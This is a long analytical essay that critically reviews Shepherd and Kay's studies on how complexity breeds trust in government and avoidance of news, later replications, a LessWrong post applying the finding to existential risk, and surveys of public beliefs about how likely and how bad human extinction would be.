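The right-hand column, which Shepherd and Kay don't mention in their abstract, changes the meaning of the study. People who felt little affected by the recession became more willing to read bad news about the economy after a complicated account of it. The coefficient for negative articles was 0.93 for them and −0.85 for people who felt strongly affected. In a model of this kind, the effect on someone who felt affected to an average degree lies halfway between the two, at 0.04, which is close to zero. Study 4 therefore doesn't show that complexity makes the public in general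 turn away. It suggests that complexity might even make people more curious about a danger that most of them don't feel in their own lives.

In the paper's procedure, participants also did the reading before they answered the question about being affected. If the economics chapter changed how affected they felt, the comparison between the two groups is less reliable than it appears.

The finding about positive articles is the paper's best evidence that people weren't simply bored. If the chapter had put them off economics altogether, they should have lost interest in good news too, but they didn't. Shepherd and Kay's explanation is that good news doesn't threaten people's faith in the government.

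They had checked this beforehand by asking 62 other people how much each title seemed to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy. On a nine-point scale, the negative titles averaged 4.80, the vague ones 3.46 and the positive ones 3.03. The vague titles seemed hardly more threatening to the government than the positive ones, yet the complex account led strongly affected people to avoid only the vague ones. The vague and positive titles differed much more in how cheerful they sounded, averaging −0.22 and 1.83 on a scale from −4 to 4. So people may have been protecting their mood rather than their trust in the government, and the results of Study 4 fit either explanation.

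### The whole chain in one experiment

Shepherd and Kay ran Study 5 in spring 2010 with 58 Canadians. The study used the same two accounts of the economy and then measured every step of the chain in order. To measure helplessness, the researchers listed 18 ways of getting through a recession, such as shopping at thrift stores or walking dogs for money, and asked people to tick those they could do. They treated fewer ticks as a sign of greater helplessness.

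| Measure | Simple account | Complex account | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 9) | 4.97 | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Ways of coping ticked (0 to 18) | 7.23 | 5.07 | 0.74 |
| Dependence on the government (1 to 9) | 3.64 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the government (1 to 9) | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.75 |
| Wish to avoid economic news (1 to 7) | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.72 |

Every measure moved a fair amount in the predicted direction. But people who had read the complex account still scored below the midpoint on dependence, trust and avoidance. On the whole they still wanted to know about the economy, though less strongly than the others did, so the experiment does not show that complexity makes people prefer ignorance.

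The results are also hard to reconcile with Study 4, where the same two texts had opposite effects on how people responded to negative articles, depending on how strongly they felt affected by the recession, and little effect on people in between. In Study 5, the complex text increased avoidance across the whole sample. The Canadians in Study 5 may have felt more affected by the recession, but there were only 58 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

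Shepherd and Kay tested the whole chain with structural equation modelling, which fits several regressions at once and checks how well the assumed paths reproduce the correlations in the data. Their model ran from the text to helplessness, dependence, trust and finally avoidance. The indirect effects were significant, and a test of overall fit didn't reject the model (p = .13), though with so few people that test would miss many errors. Another measure of fit, the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), was .12. Lower values are better, and researchers usually regard anything above .10 as poor, but the figure is unstable in so small a sample.

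Two alternative models fitted worse, with RMSEAs of .20 and .37. Both only rearranged dependence, trust and avoidance, and neither allowed for the text affecting each answer separately. For example, a dense economics chapter might tire readers, so that they tick fewer boxes on a long list and also want less economic news, without one causing the other.

People said how dependent they were on the government, then how much they trusted it, and finally answered the avoidance questions. This order is also a problem because they may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The link between trust and avoidance appeared only among those who had read the complex text. Shepherd and Kay take this as a sign that the avoidance was motivated, but it also means that the evidence for the step from trust to avoidance comes from roughly half of 58 people.

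### How far the five studies can be trusted

The most consistent finding is that people who read a harder text trusted the government more, which held in all three experiments that measured trust (d between 0.61 and 0.75). But the samples were very small. Even if the true effect is 0.61, an experiment with 24 people in each group would produce a significant result only about half the time, and Studies 1 and 2 would both produce one a little over a quarter of the time. Shepherd and Kay may have been lucky, or small studies without significant results may have gone unpublished, in which case the published effects are probably too large.

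Several important p-values were also close to .05, including those for the comparison of 40 and 240 years, for trust in Studies 1 and 2, and for vague articles in Study 4 (p = .04). The clearest exception is the interaction for negative articles, at about .001. One p-value near .05 means little, but a real and fairly strong effect should usually produce some much smaller p-values. In 2011 few psychologists preregistered their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Shepherd and Kay report no preregistration, so nobody can check whether they had planned these comparisons.

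Random assignment shows that the texts changed people's answers, barring chance, but not that complexity was the reason. In Studies 4 and 5 the simple text came from a blog and the complex one from an academic book, so they probably also differed in tone, authority and dullness. The researchers also measured helplessness, dependence and trust without changing any of them independently. To test the last step directly, researchers could raise some people's trust in the government and see whether they then avoided bad news about it.

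"Complexity" in these studies also mostly meant that people felt they didn't understand. The technical texts in Studies 1 and 2 were hard to read because of their jargon, and the check in Study 4 asked whether people felt they didn't understand the economy. Only one question, in Study 3, was clearly about how many things managers of energy resources must consider. An issue with complicated causes that are easy to explain might not have the same effect.

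Shepherd and Kay acknowledged that they could not show that avoidance keeps people ignorant, because they had no data following people over time. They also pointed to the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that some people confront difficult issues, and suggested that personality probably matters. They advised educators to make issues easy to understand, stress causes that individuals can influence and play down the catastrophe. Weick had recommended something similar in 1984, though his aim was to keep people calm enough to think.

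### Replications of the theories

No one appears to have published a direct replication of any of the five studies, but researchers have repeated some of the work Shepherd and Kay relied on, with mostly disappointing results.

The largest test of compensatory control is in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018), which Kay co-wrote. The researchers repeated an experiment from Kay's 2008 paper in which people recalled a recent pleasant event that they either had or hadn't controlled, then said how far they believed that God or some other nonhuman entity controlled events. The original experiment had nine people in each group. The new one had 829 people, 438 in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States, and the researchers settled their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

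Recalling an uncontrollable event didn't strengthen belief in a controlling God. In the Netherlands, belief averaged 2.55 on a seven-point scale after people recalled an uncontrollable event and 2.76 after they recalled a controllable one. In the United States, the averages were 3.37 and 3.20. Measured by Bayes factors, the hypothesis of no effect predicted the data about five times better than the alternative in the Netherlands and eleven times better in the United States.

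But the memory task also failed to change how much control people felt they had over their lives. Participants recalled the right kind of event, and those asked for an uncontrollable one rated it as uncontrollable. But one of them described a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, a pleasant surprise that is unlikely to make anyone feel powerless. The experiment therefore couldn't test what people do when they lose control, though it did show that a popular way of studying the question doesn't work. In the American sample, people who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, as the theory predicts, but the Dutch sample did not show this relationship.

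Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, had already tried several ways of making people feel less in control. Across seven experiments, they found no effect on whether people saw patterns that weren't there. They also reanalysed an earlier meta-analysis of such experiments and found strong evidence of publication bias. According to Hoogeveen and colleagues, the corrected estimate was still a modest average correlation of about 0.19.

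These failures don't refute Shepherd and Kay, who gave people difficult texts instead of asking them for memories. In the three experiments for which they report a check, the texts did make people feel they understood less. Belief in God is also a different outcome from trust in government. The 2008 paper covered both, but FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the test by Hoogeveen and colleagues. The atlas may be missing other tests. Another entry, *A functional basis for structure-seeking*, covers the related claim that people pursue their goals more readily when the world seems orderly. The multi-laboratory project Many Labs 2 tested that claim and found no support for it.

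The evidence on system justification is also mixed. In a 2005 experiment, Kay, Jost and Young had people read an article that either criticised or praised the state of their country. Those who read the criticism were more likely to associate obesity with laziness, which the researchers interpreted as blaming victims to defend the system. Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues tried to reproduce these results in two preregistered experiments (*A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan*, 2026) and found none of the predicted effects, according to FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*.

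Kakimoto and Kitamura (2025), in *Examining the impact of system threat on evaluation of the poor*, adapted the method to poverty in two experiments with 228 and 230 Japanese participants. Participants recognised that the article used as a threat was highly critical of Japanese society, but it didn't change their view of the poor. In the first experiment, those who read it scored slightly lower on a questionnaire measuring support for the system (3.66 compared with 3.96), though this could have been chance. The theory predicts the opposite, that people under threat will defend the system more. Japanese participants may respond differently from North Americans, so a large American replication would be more informative.

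Surveys have raised doubts about another part of the theory, the claim that disadvantaged people are especially inclined to defend the system that disadvantages them. Brandt (2013) tested this claim with data from many years in the United States and from countries around the world. FORRT's *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance on behalf of the system* reports that the average effect was practically zero or in the opposite direction. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) argue in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)* that attachment to social groups can explain why disadvantaged people sometimes support the system, without a separate motive to defend it. In *Finding (dis)advantaged system justifiers*, Kesberg et al. (2023) describe the evidence as sometimes contradictory and ask which people the theory fits best.

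Shepherd and Kay need only the narrower claim that people come to trust a government because they depend on it. Both co-wrote a later review (Friesen, Laurin and colleagues, 2018) that still listed dependence among the circumstances likely to lead people to defend the status quo and to show "motivated ignorance".

*Compensatory Control Theory and Public Opinion on Nuclear Policy* (Anderson and Reedy, 2019) is the nearest test involving a large technological danger. It used a national survey to examine whether compensatory control helps explain Americans' views on government involvement in storing spent nuclear fuel, and found mixed support.

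## Late 2011: the finding is applied to existential risk

*Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk*, a one-paragraph post on LessWrong, applied Shepherd and Kay's finding to human extinction, which they had not written about. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, two years earlier. The writer of the post reported that people who know little about a problem tend not to find out more, and that the larger and more complex it looks, the more they avoid learning about it and the more they trust existing institutions, such as the government, to handle it. This might explain why people are so unwilling to look at existential risk, since hardly any problem is larger. The writer suggested starting with existential risks that are easier to understand, such as large asteroids.

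### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument needs a premise about complexity (the fourth below) that the writer left unstated.

1. The larger a problem looks, the more people avoid learning about it.
2. The more complex a problem looks, the more people avoid learning about it.
3. Existential risk is about the largest problem there is.
4. Existential risk also looks complex to most people.
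5. Therefore people avoid learning about existential risk, which is why so few look into it.

None of the experiments reported in the paper varied scale, so the claim about scale was not one of its findings. The mistake is understandable, because Shepherd and Kay conclude that avoidance is strongest for the issues people think "most urgent and serious". But their evidence concerned how near the oil shortage was and how directly people felt the recession affected them.

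Feeling affected by the recession is the closest thing in the paper to a measure of scale, since harm to each person is one part of scale. The results for it don't support the post. Overall, people who felt more affected were more interested in reading about the recession, whether the news was good, bad or vague. Among people given the complicated account of the economy, those who felt more affected had no extra interest in bad or vague news, but they weren't keener than others to avoid it.

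A defender of the post could appeal to a broader version of the theory. Friesen and colleagues list threat, alongside dependence, as a likely cause of motivated ignorance, and destruction is the greatest threat a society can face. But when Shepherd and Kay made the oil shortage more threatening by moving it two centuries closer, avoidance barely changed on average. To test scale directly, researchers could tell three groups that the same pandemic would kill a million people, a billion or everyone, keep the explanation equally simple, and then offer each group something to read.

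The claim about complexity has better support, but in the oil study, complexity clearly predicted avoidance only among people who read that the shortage was near. People who think extinction is centuries away resemble those who read that the shortage was remote, so the theory gives no reason to expect complexity to make them avoid the subject. The theory applies best to people who already believe extinction could happen in their lifetime, and they are probably not the people whose indifference most needs explaining.

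This objection depends on the contrast between the two groups, which was only borderline significant. Across both groups, complexity predicted avoidance with a standardised coefficient of 0.27, a result much less likely to be due to chance (p < .001). If the contrast was due to chance, complexity may also discourage people from reading about remote dangers, which would make the post's explanation more plausible.

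The writer also treated knowing little about a problem as the same as feeling unable to understand it. Shepherd and Kay's explanation starts with the feeling, and they note that people who know very little often overrate their own understanding. In 2011, most of the public had probably never read about engineered pandemics. People who haven't read about them probably aren't confused by them, so they have no confusion to escape by trusting the government.

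Extinction is among the largest problems by total loss, but people can only be put off by the scale they perceive. If Yudkowsky was right that people hardly feel the difference between millions of deaths and everyone's death, then extinction seems to them about as large as other disasters, and its extra size can't be what puts them off.

The writer offered no evidence that existential risks look complex, and the advice about asteroids assumes that at least one of them doesn't.

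### Starting with asteroids

The advice makes sense only if complexity puts people off more than scale does. An asteroid and a pandemic that would each kill everyone are equally large problems, so if scale alone put people off, they would avoid both.

Even if complexity is the obstacle, asteroids are an awkward introduction to existential risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* argues that a natural hazard such as an asteroid is extremely unlikely to cause extinction within a century or so. Humanity has survived such hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, but has no track record with the new ones it is creating. An asteroid strike is therefore more like the oil shortage 240 years away, for which complexity made no clear difference. Simplifying a remote danger may not attract more attention if complexity wasn't driving people away. A newcomer who learns how unlikely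 an impact is might also reasonably conclude that extinction isn't worth much thought.

Shepherd and Kay's advice to stress causes that individuals can influence also fits asteroids badly. They suspected that people think their own behaviour can help only with straightforward problems. An asteroid is a straightforward problem, but no individual causes it or can stop it. Space agencies already track asteroids, which makes this risk unusually easy to leave to the government.

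Another difficulty is that an asteroid impact may not feel real. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) summarises the writer Walsh's argument about the availability heuristic, people's tendency to be swayed by whatever is most visible in their own experience. Nobody has seen an asteroid on a collision course with Earth, so people treat the threat as unreal regardless of the statistics. Walsh makes the same point about a disease that threatens everyone. But people have lived through smaller pandemics, so a pandemic may feel more real than an asteroid even though it is harder to understand.

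The proposal also assumes that interest in asteroids would carry over to harder subjects. To test this, researchers could give half of a group an article about asteroids and the other half an article on something unrelated, then offer everyone an article about AI. If both halves were equally likely to accept, that would be evidence against the assumption.

### Were the topics too political?

One commenter objected that the experiments used politically charged subjects, singling out the study about oil, and suspected that participants were reacting as members of a political camp. Shepherd and Kay open their paper with a quotation from a parent furious that a school might show *An Inconvenient Truth*, which he accused of "blaming our nation" for global warming. The commenter still thought that the theory, if true, would be an important insight into "ugh fields", the forum's name for subjects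 that people flinch away from.

But none of the five studies was about climate change, and probably few students had a party position to defend on Plasma Toroid Fusion. In every study except the one about oil, the researchers also decided who read the complicated text. Supporters of each party should therefore have ended up in both groups, so party loyalty alone can't easily explain why the groups' average answers differed.

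However, the studies of fusion and biofuel didn't measure avoidance, so all the evidence about it comes from oil and the recession, which politicians were arguing about at the time. Complicated texts might make people avoid a subject only when they have a political position to defend. The commenter was right to be most suspicious of the oil study, in which people rated the complexity themselves and those who gave higher ratings may also have had different politics. A better test would use a frightening subject that the parties weren't fighting over, and in 2011 several extinction risks would have qualified.

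### Leaving it to the specialists

Another commenter doubted that there was any bias to explain. Most people have little time or money to spare, and one person's effort makes almost no difference to a global danger, so it is sensible to leave such problems to specialists, who mostly work for the government. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, everyone would have to study every existential risk in their spare time, knowing this would have "approximately 0.0% impact".

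Economists call this rational ignorance, which means choosing not to learn something because learning it would cost more than it is worth. The idea is usually traced to Anthony Downs, who applied it to voters in 1957. In its simplest form, learning is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that what you learn will lead you to change the outcome, *B* is the value of that change, and *c* is the cost of learning.

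Suppose Ruth, the invented respondent from earlier, would need ten hours to learn about engineered pandemics and values that time at £150. She would then write a letter that has one chance in 100 billion of preventing extinction. If she considers only her own life and values it at £2 million, the expected benefit is 0.002 pence, and she should spend the ten hours on something else. If she gives equal weight to the lives of all 8 billion people, the expected benefit is £160,000. The commenter's argument therefore works well for someone who is thinking only of themselves, or who thinks the chance of making a difference is far smaller, but for an altruist the scale of extinction is a reason to learn more.

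The commenter had asked how many people have any meaningful control over existential risks. Someone answered that anyone who had donated to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, had such control, "plus others". Donating gives people more influence than only worrying, though a donor still has to learn enough to choose a recipient.

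Shepherd and Kay partly agree with the commenter. They acknowledge that modern societies leave health to doctors and buildings to engineers, and they cite a survey in which 88% of adults thought it very important for politicians to understand economics and 62% thought it very important for ordinary citizens to. In a footnote, they allow that the first link in their chain, from not understanding an issue to depending on the government, may not involve a psychological motive.

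They object to leaving everything to specialists because, although an engineer can fix an unstable building, only the public acting together can solve problems it helps to cause, such as global warming. That is a good reason for the public to act, but it doesn't give any one person more influence, so it doesn't refute the commenter's point.

The paper's best evidence against rational ignorance is that the complicated account didn't put strongly affected people off good news. It should have done so if they had merely decided that economics would take too much effort. Even this evidence may not carry over to extinction. News about a recession can help someone decide whether to change jobs, but news about extinction risks has few private uses, so people have a better excuse for ignoring it.

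Four kinds of experiment could separate the two explanations more clearly.

| What researchers could do | If people are rationally ignorant | If people are protecting their trust in the government |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a one-minute summary of the risk at no cost | Most accept or don't mind either way | Some refuse, and a few would pay to avoid it |
| Offer good and bad news that is equally useful | Similar interest in both | Less interest in the bad news |
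| Give readers a real say in how to spend £1 million on prevention | Much more interest | A smaller increase, or none |
| Tell people that the government is neglecting the risk | More interest | Less interest |

A correlation between trust in the government and lack of interest would not settle the matter, because someone with good grounds for thinking the government competent also has less reason to study the problem.

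### Four predictions

The claim that scale drives people away needs separate evidence. The rest of the post's explanation, together with the psychology behind it, leads to four predictions that later surveys and experiments can test.

1. **People see existential risks as unusually complex.** They should rate them as harder to understand than familiar public problems such as crime or unemployment.
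2. **Complexity predicts avoidance of existential risks.** People who find a particular risk more complex should be less willing to learn about it, especially if they think it could happen soon. The prediction fails if people find AI bewildering and read about it anyway.
3. **Trust in the government carries the effect.** Complexity should increase trust, and trust should in turn make people avoid the subject. If people distrust the government on a risk and still don't want to read about it, something else is putting them off.
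4. **Simpler extinction risks get more attention.** Asteroids should come to mind more readily than AI, and people should be more willing to read about them, provided they think the two are about equally likely to cause extinction.

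## 2013 to 2019: the first surveys on how likely and how bad extinction would be

People might pay little attention to extinction because they think it is practically impossible, or because they don't think it would be much worse than other disasters. The forum post assumed instead that people see an enormous danger and turn away from it. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers began asking the public how likely extinction is and how bad it would be.

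### Four countries in 2013

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of 2,073 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, carried out in January and February 2013. Asked how likely it was that humans would be "wiped out" within 100 years, 24% put the chance at 50% or more, and 54% said the same about the end of "our existing way of life". The figure for extinction was highest in the US (30%) and lowest in the UK (19%). It was 28% among people born after 1977 and 14% among those born before 1946. The paper also describes a web survey from 2004 in which 45% of 600 people thought that humans would become extinct, though many expected this to take 500 to 1,000 years.

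If a quarter of the public really believed this, disbelief could hardly explain why that quarter pays so little attention. But the result depends on the 11 answers people could choose from, each of which paired a phrase with a probability. The lowest three were "no chance, almost no chance" (1 in 100), "very slight possibility" (1 in 10) and "slight possibility" (2 in 10). The scale comes from research on what consumers intend to buy, where a chance of 1 in 10,000 hardly matters. Someone who thought extinction that unlikely had no way to say so, and anyone who chose "very slight possibility" was recorded as believing in a 10% chance.

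The average answer was 2.47 on this scale of 0 to 10. Randle and Eckersley convert it to a 25% chance, which is probably too high for this reason. The scale may have distorted the 24% figure less, because that figure only includes respondents who chose "fairly good possibility" or something stronger. Still, some of them may have picked the middle option because they had no idea.

Randle and Eckersley doubted that people had weighed the specific risks, and thought the answers reflected general unease about the future. People who thought extinction more likely worried more about public issues such as terrorism and climate change (a correlation of 0.26), but they also worried more about personal matters such as retirement and loneliness (0.23) and reported somewhat more stress (0.15). The question may have measured mood almost as much as beliefs about extinction.

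The survey also included six statements about how to respond to the future, two for each of the attitudes that Randle and Eckersley call activism, nihilism and fundamentalism. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each, and how this differed between people who put the chance of extinction below 50% and those who put it at 50% or more.

| Statement (shortened) | Everyone | Chance below 50% | Chance 50% or more |
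|---|---|---|---|
| Activism: we need to transform our worldview and way of life | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Activism: hope rests with a growing global movement | 68% | 69% | 65% |
| Nihilism: the future looks grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 48% | 44% | 60% |
| Nihilism: enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 34% | 32% | 38% |
| Fundamentalism: we face a final conflict between good and evil | 36% | 29% | 58% |
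| Fundamentalism: we need to return to traditional religious teachings | 35% | 31% | 47% |

People who thought extinction likely were more inclined to retreat into private life, which seems to support the 2011 idea, but they were about as keen on activism as everyone else. At least a quarter of all respondents agreed with both the first activist statement and the first nihilist one. None of the statements was about learning. Even for the closest one, about not worrying, agreement was slightly lower among people who expected the end of our way of life (33% compared with 35%).

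The largest gap was in belief in a final conflict between good and evil, and 47% of US respondents believed in one. Some respondents, particularly in the US, may therefore have had a religious apocalypse in mind when they said that humans would be wiped out. People who expect God to end the world may see little reason to read about risks such as engineered pandemics.

### From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100

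Four years later, the mathematician and entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg got very different answers from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. He asked about the next 50 years and offered 18 possible answers, six of them below 1%. He presented the surveys in *Social science as a lens on effective charity* (Greenberg, 2017), a talk at an effective altruism conference.

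In his first survey, the median (middle) estimate was 1 in 10 million (0.00001%). Three repeats gave higher medians, up to 1 in 100, according to *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In every survey, more than 30% of people put the chance below 1 in 10 million. Yet the means ranged from 11% to 18%, because between 11% and 18% of respondents put the chance at 50% or higher.

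The same question, asked of more than 200 people each time, produced both the lowest and the highest median. This can happen when opinion is split. In an invented example, 52 out of 100 people answer 0.00001%, 33 answer 1% and 15 answer 80%. The median is 0.00001% and the mean is about 12%. If three people move from the lowest answer to 1%, the median becomes 1%, which is 100,000 times higher, while the mean barely changes. Neither figure describes a typical person, since the median depends on which group contains the middle person and the mean depends mostly on the 15 people who answered 80%.

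People's estimates also depend on the period they are asked about. The 80,000 Hours article reports a median estimate of 75% for the chance of extinction when the question gave no time limit, which is reasonable given that humanity will die out eventually. A 2017 national survey that also gave no time limit found that the median American saw about a one-in-three chance of extinction from climate change. Greenberg got a similar figure with the same question, but the median fell to 1% when he limited it to 50 years.

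Wiblin (2017), in *Spencer Greenberg on speeding up social science 10-fold*, went beyond the evidence in concluding that most Americans think extinction in the next century incredibly unlikely. Greenberg's respondents were younger and more at home with technology than the general public, and at least half of those in one of his surveys put the chance at around 1% or more. An 80,000 Hours article says more cautiously that a significant number of people, perhaps over a quarter, think the chance is tiny. Todd (2017), *The case for reducing existential risk*, is a shorter version of that article posted on a forum. Todd commented there in 2022 that if he rewrote the article he would try to avoid the question of what people believe, because surveys disagree so much.

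### Asking people to type a number

In July 2018 a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Respondents typed a percentage for each of three periods instead of choosing from a list, then used a slider to show how confident they were, from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure").

| | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
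|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean chance of extinction | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Typed exactly 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Typed 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| Median confidence | 80 | 65 | 57 |

A minority again pulled up the means. On the 100-year question, the 13% of respondents who answered 50% or more account for at least 6.5 percentage points of the 16% mean. Half the respondents read "go extinct" and half read "be wiped out", the wording in Randle and Eckersley's 2013 survey. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the wording doesn't explain why Randle and Eckersley got higher figures.

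The format probably explains some of the gap. Only 5% typed a number between 0 and 1 for the next 50 years, whereas a large share of Greenberg's respondents chose tiny probabilities from a list. People seem to use 0% or 1% to mean "very unlikely" unless someone suggests a smaller number. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament found an even larger effect. When they asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

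Neither figure can be what the graduates really believed. Most people probably have a vague sense that extinction is unlikely, and they turn it into whatever kind of number the question prompts. The confidence ratings also suggest this. Many of the 395 Americans said they were totally sure of their estimates, yet 49 volunteered in a comment box that they rarely or never thought about the subject. They may have been sure that extinction was unlikely without being sure of any particular figure.

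The survey also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the government prioritises preventing extinction and how much it should. The medians were 2.5 and 6.2. People who thought extinction likelier wanted its prevention to have a higher priority, but the correlation was only about 0.18 for each period, so differences in estimated likelihood account for about 3% of the variation in the priority people wanted. The correlation is surely weak partly because the estimates were so unreliable. Respondents also didn't have to say what the government should do less of, and people tend to want more priority for nearly everything.

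Disbelief can therefore explain some people's inattention, but probably not most people's. In the Mechanical Turk surveys, roughly a fifth to a third of respondents treated extinction as practically impossible, depending on the period and the format. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, later found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5% in the US and 15% in China. About three quarters of people in each country put the chance at 1% or more, and even 1% would be serious to anyone who took it literally. They warn, however, that such figures could depend heavily on wording.

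### Parfit's question

People who accept that extinction could happen may still not think it far worse than other catastrophes. Parfit predicted this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a thought experiment that compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit himself thought the greater difference was between the two wars, because the future could be so long. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed so far. He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would regret the loss of all future happiness. Others care little about that total but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret losing the greatest achievements, which probably lie ahead.

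Schubert, Caviola and Faber were the first to test his prediction, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a series of studies with about 2,500 people in Britain and the US. They began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. When asked how strongly they felt that humanity should prevent it, the 183 gave an average rating of 6.0 out of 7. Coleman and colleagues later found that somewhat fewer people, between 66% and 70%, thought extinction would be bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

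For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's three outcomes to no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population and a catastrophe that kills 100%. They replaced "peace" because it has pleasant associations of its own, and chose 80% instead of 99% to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. People ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last, as most did, then said which difference was greater in terms of badness:

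- the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or
- the difference between 80% dying and 100% dying.

The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference. As Parfit had expected, only a minority did so in Britain, 50 of 213 people (23%).

Other participants, assigned at random, saw one of four altered versions. In the first, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In the second, they made people sterile instead of killing them. The third kept the original outcomes but added a reminder to think about the long term and a note that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its population and go on to a long future, but could not recover from losing everyone. In the fourth, a utopian version, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived, even if it first had to recover from a catastrophe.

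| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the increases among the British and American public were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the US (p = .059). These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, and the version people read could have affected whether they were left out. But the pattern is much the same when everyone is included. In Britain, the share of all respondents who found extinction uniquely bad was 19% in the original version, 39% with the reminder and 67% with the utopia.

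Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims. When a catastrophe kills humans, the suffering and death are so vivid that people judge the outcome by them, and by that measure 80% dying does most of the harm that extinction would. People feel less sympathy for zebras, and sterilisation kills nobody, so in those cases they can give more thought to the survival of the species. A few sentences reminding people about the future doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many had also been overlooking the future.

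Another explanation is that people disagreed about what would happen to the survivors, which the original version doesn't specify. Someone who expects them to live in misery or slowly die out may think that losing 80% of humanity destroys most of the future. That person would choose the first difference even if they cared mainly about the long term. The reminder mentions recovery and the utopian version guarantees it, so both may have changed what people expected as well as what they paid attention to. A version in which humanity fully recovered to an ordinary future, without the reminder, would help separate these two effects.

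The last column of the table comes from 71 people recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups about existential risk. Almost all of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this view may be a key motive for people who devote themselves to preventing extinction. But many members of these groups had probably already read Parfit's argument, and people may also learn the view after joining.

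### How large extinction seems

Extinction would kill only a quarter more people than a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity. If most of the public judges by immediate deaths, extinction doesn't stand out from other vast catastrophes as it did for Parfit, which weakens the 2011 post's claim about scale.

That doesn't mean they think extinction is a small problem. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people would be far larger than any in history, so someone who is put off by huge problems might be put off by both. The experiment also shows less than it may seem to about how much worse people think extinction would be. People choose the second difference only if they think extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity, so someone who thinks it is 1.9 times as bad ends up in the same group as someone who thinks it is barely worse.

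The result also doesn't show scope neglect in the usual sense, which is ignoring numbers rather than ignoring the future. Anyone who only counts deaths should choose the first difference, because 80% is four times 20%. People who are numb to large numbers would choose it too, since for them almost any catastrophe is about as bad as any other. To tell these groups apart, researchers could compare no catastrophe, one that kills 20% and one that kills 90%. People who count deaths would then find the second difference greater, while people who are numb to numbers would still choose the first.

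### A mistake or a moral view

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public's answers partly reflect a failure to think about long-term consequences, and that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought carefully. As evidence, they note that people who scored higher on a test of how well they resist the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

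But someone can think hard about the future and still choose the first difference. They may believe that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is terrible for the people it kills, but it isn't worse for people who never come into existence. Only the harm to people who exist then matters, and most of that harm has already happened when 80% of them die.

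In an essay left unfinished at his death in 2017, Parfit discussed people who think most lives are worth living but accept this principle, and so would deny that the end of human history is bad. He also mentioned pessimists who reach the same conclusion because they think it wrong to bring children into a life of suffering. He rejected both positions. In a talk on the same subject, he argued that the principle has plainly false implications. For example, it implies that we do nothing wrong by adopting a policy that makes life much worse for future generations, as long as the policy also changes which people are born. But he acknowledged that many of the philosophers who had written about this problem thought we have weaker reasons to care about such effects on future people. Members of the public who give most weight to people alive today therefore hold a position that some specialists defend.

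The survey evidence suggests that some respondents do hold this view. After being reminded that extinction would leave humanity with no future, half of the British respondents and 61% of the Americans still chose the first difference. Schubert and colleagues also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a belief that supports Parfit's view. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, close to the midpoint.

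The utopian version suggests that few people hold the strict form of the principle, under which a marvellous future for people not yet born shouldn't affect the answer. Describing such a future led most respondents to choose the second difference, so they seem to give future lives some weight, at least if those lives are good enough. Coleman and colleagues found something similar when they asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who die.

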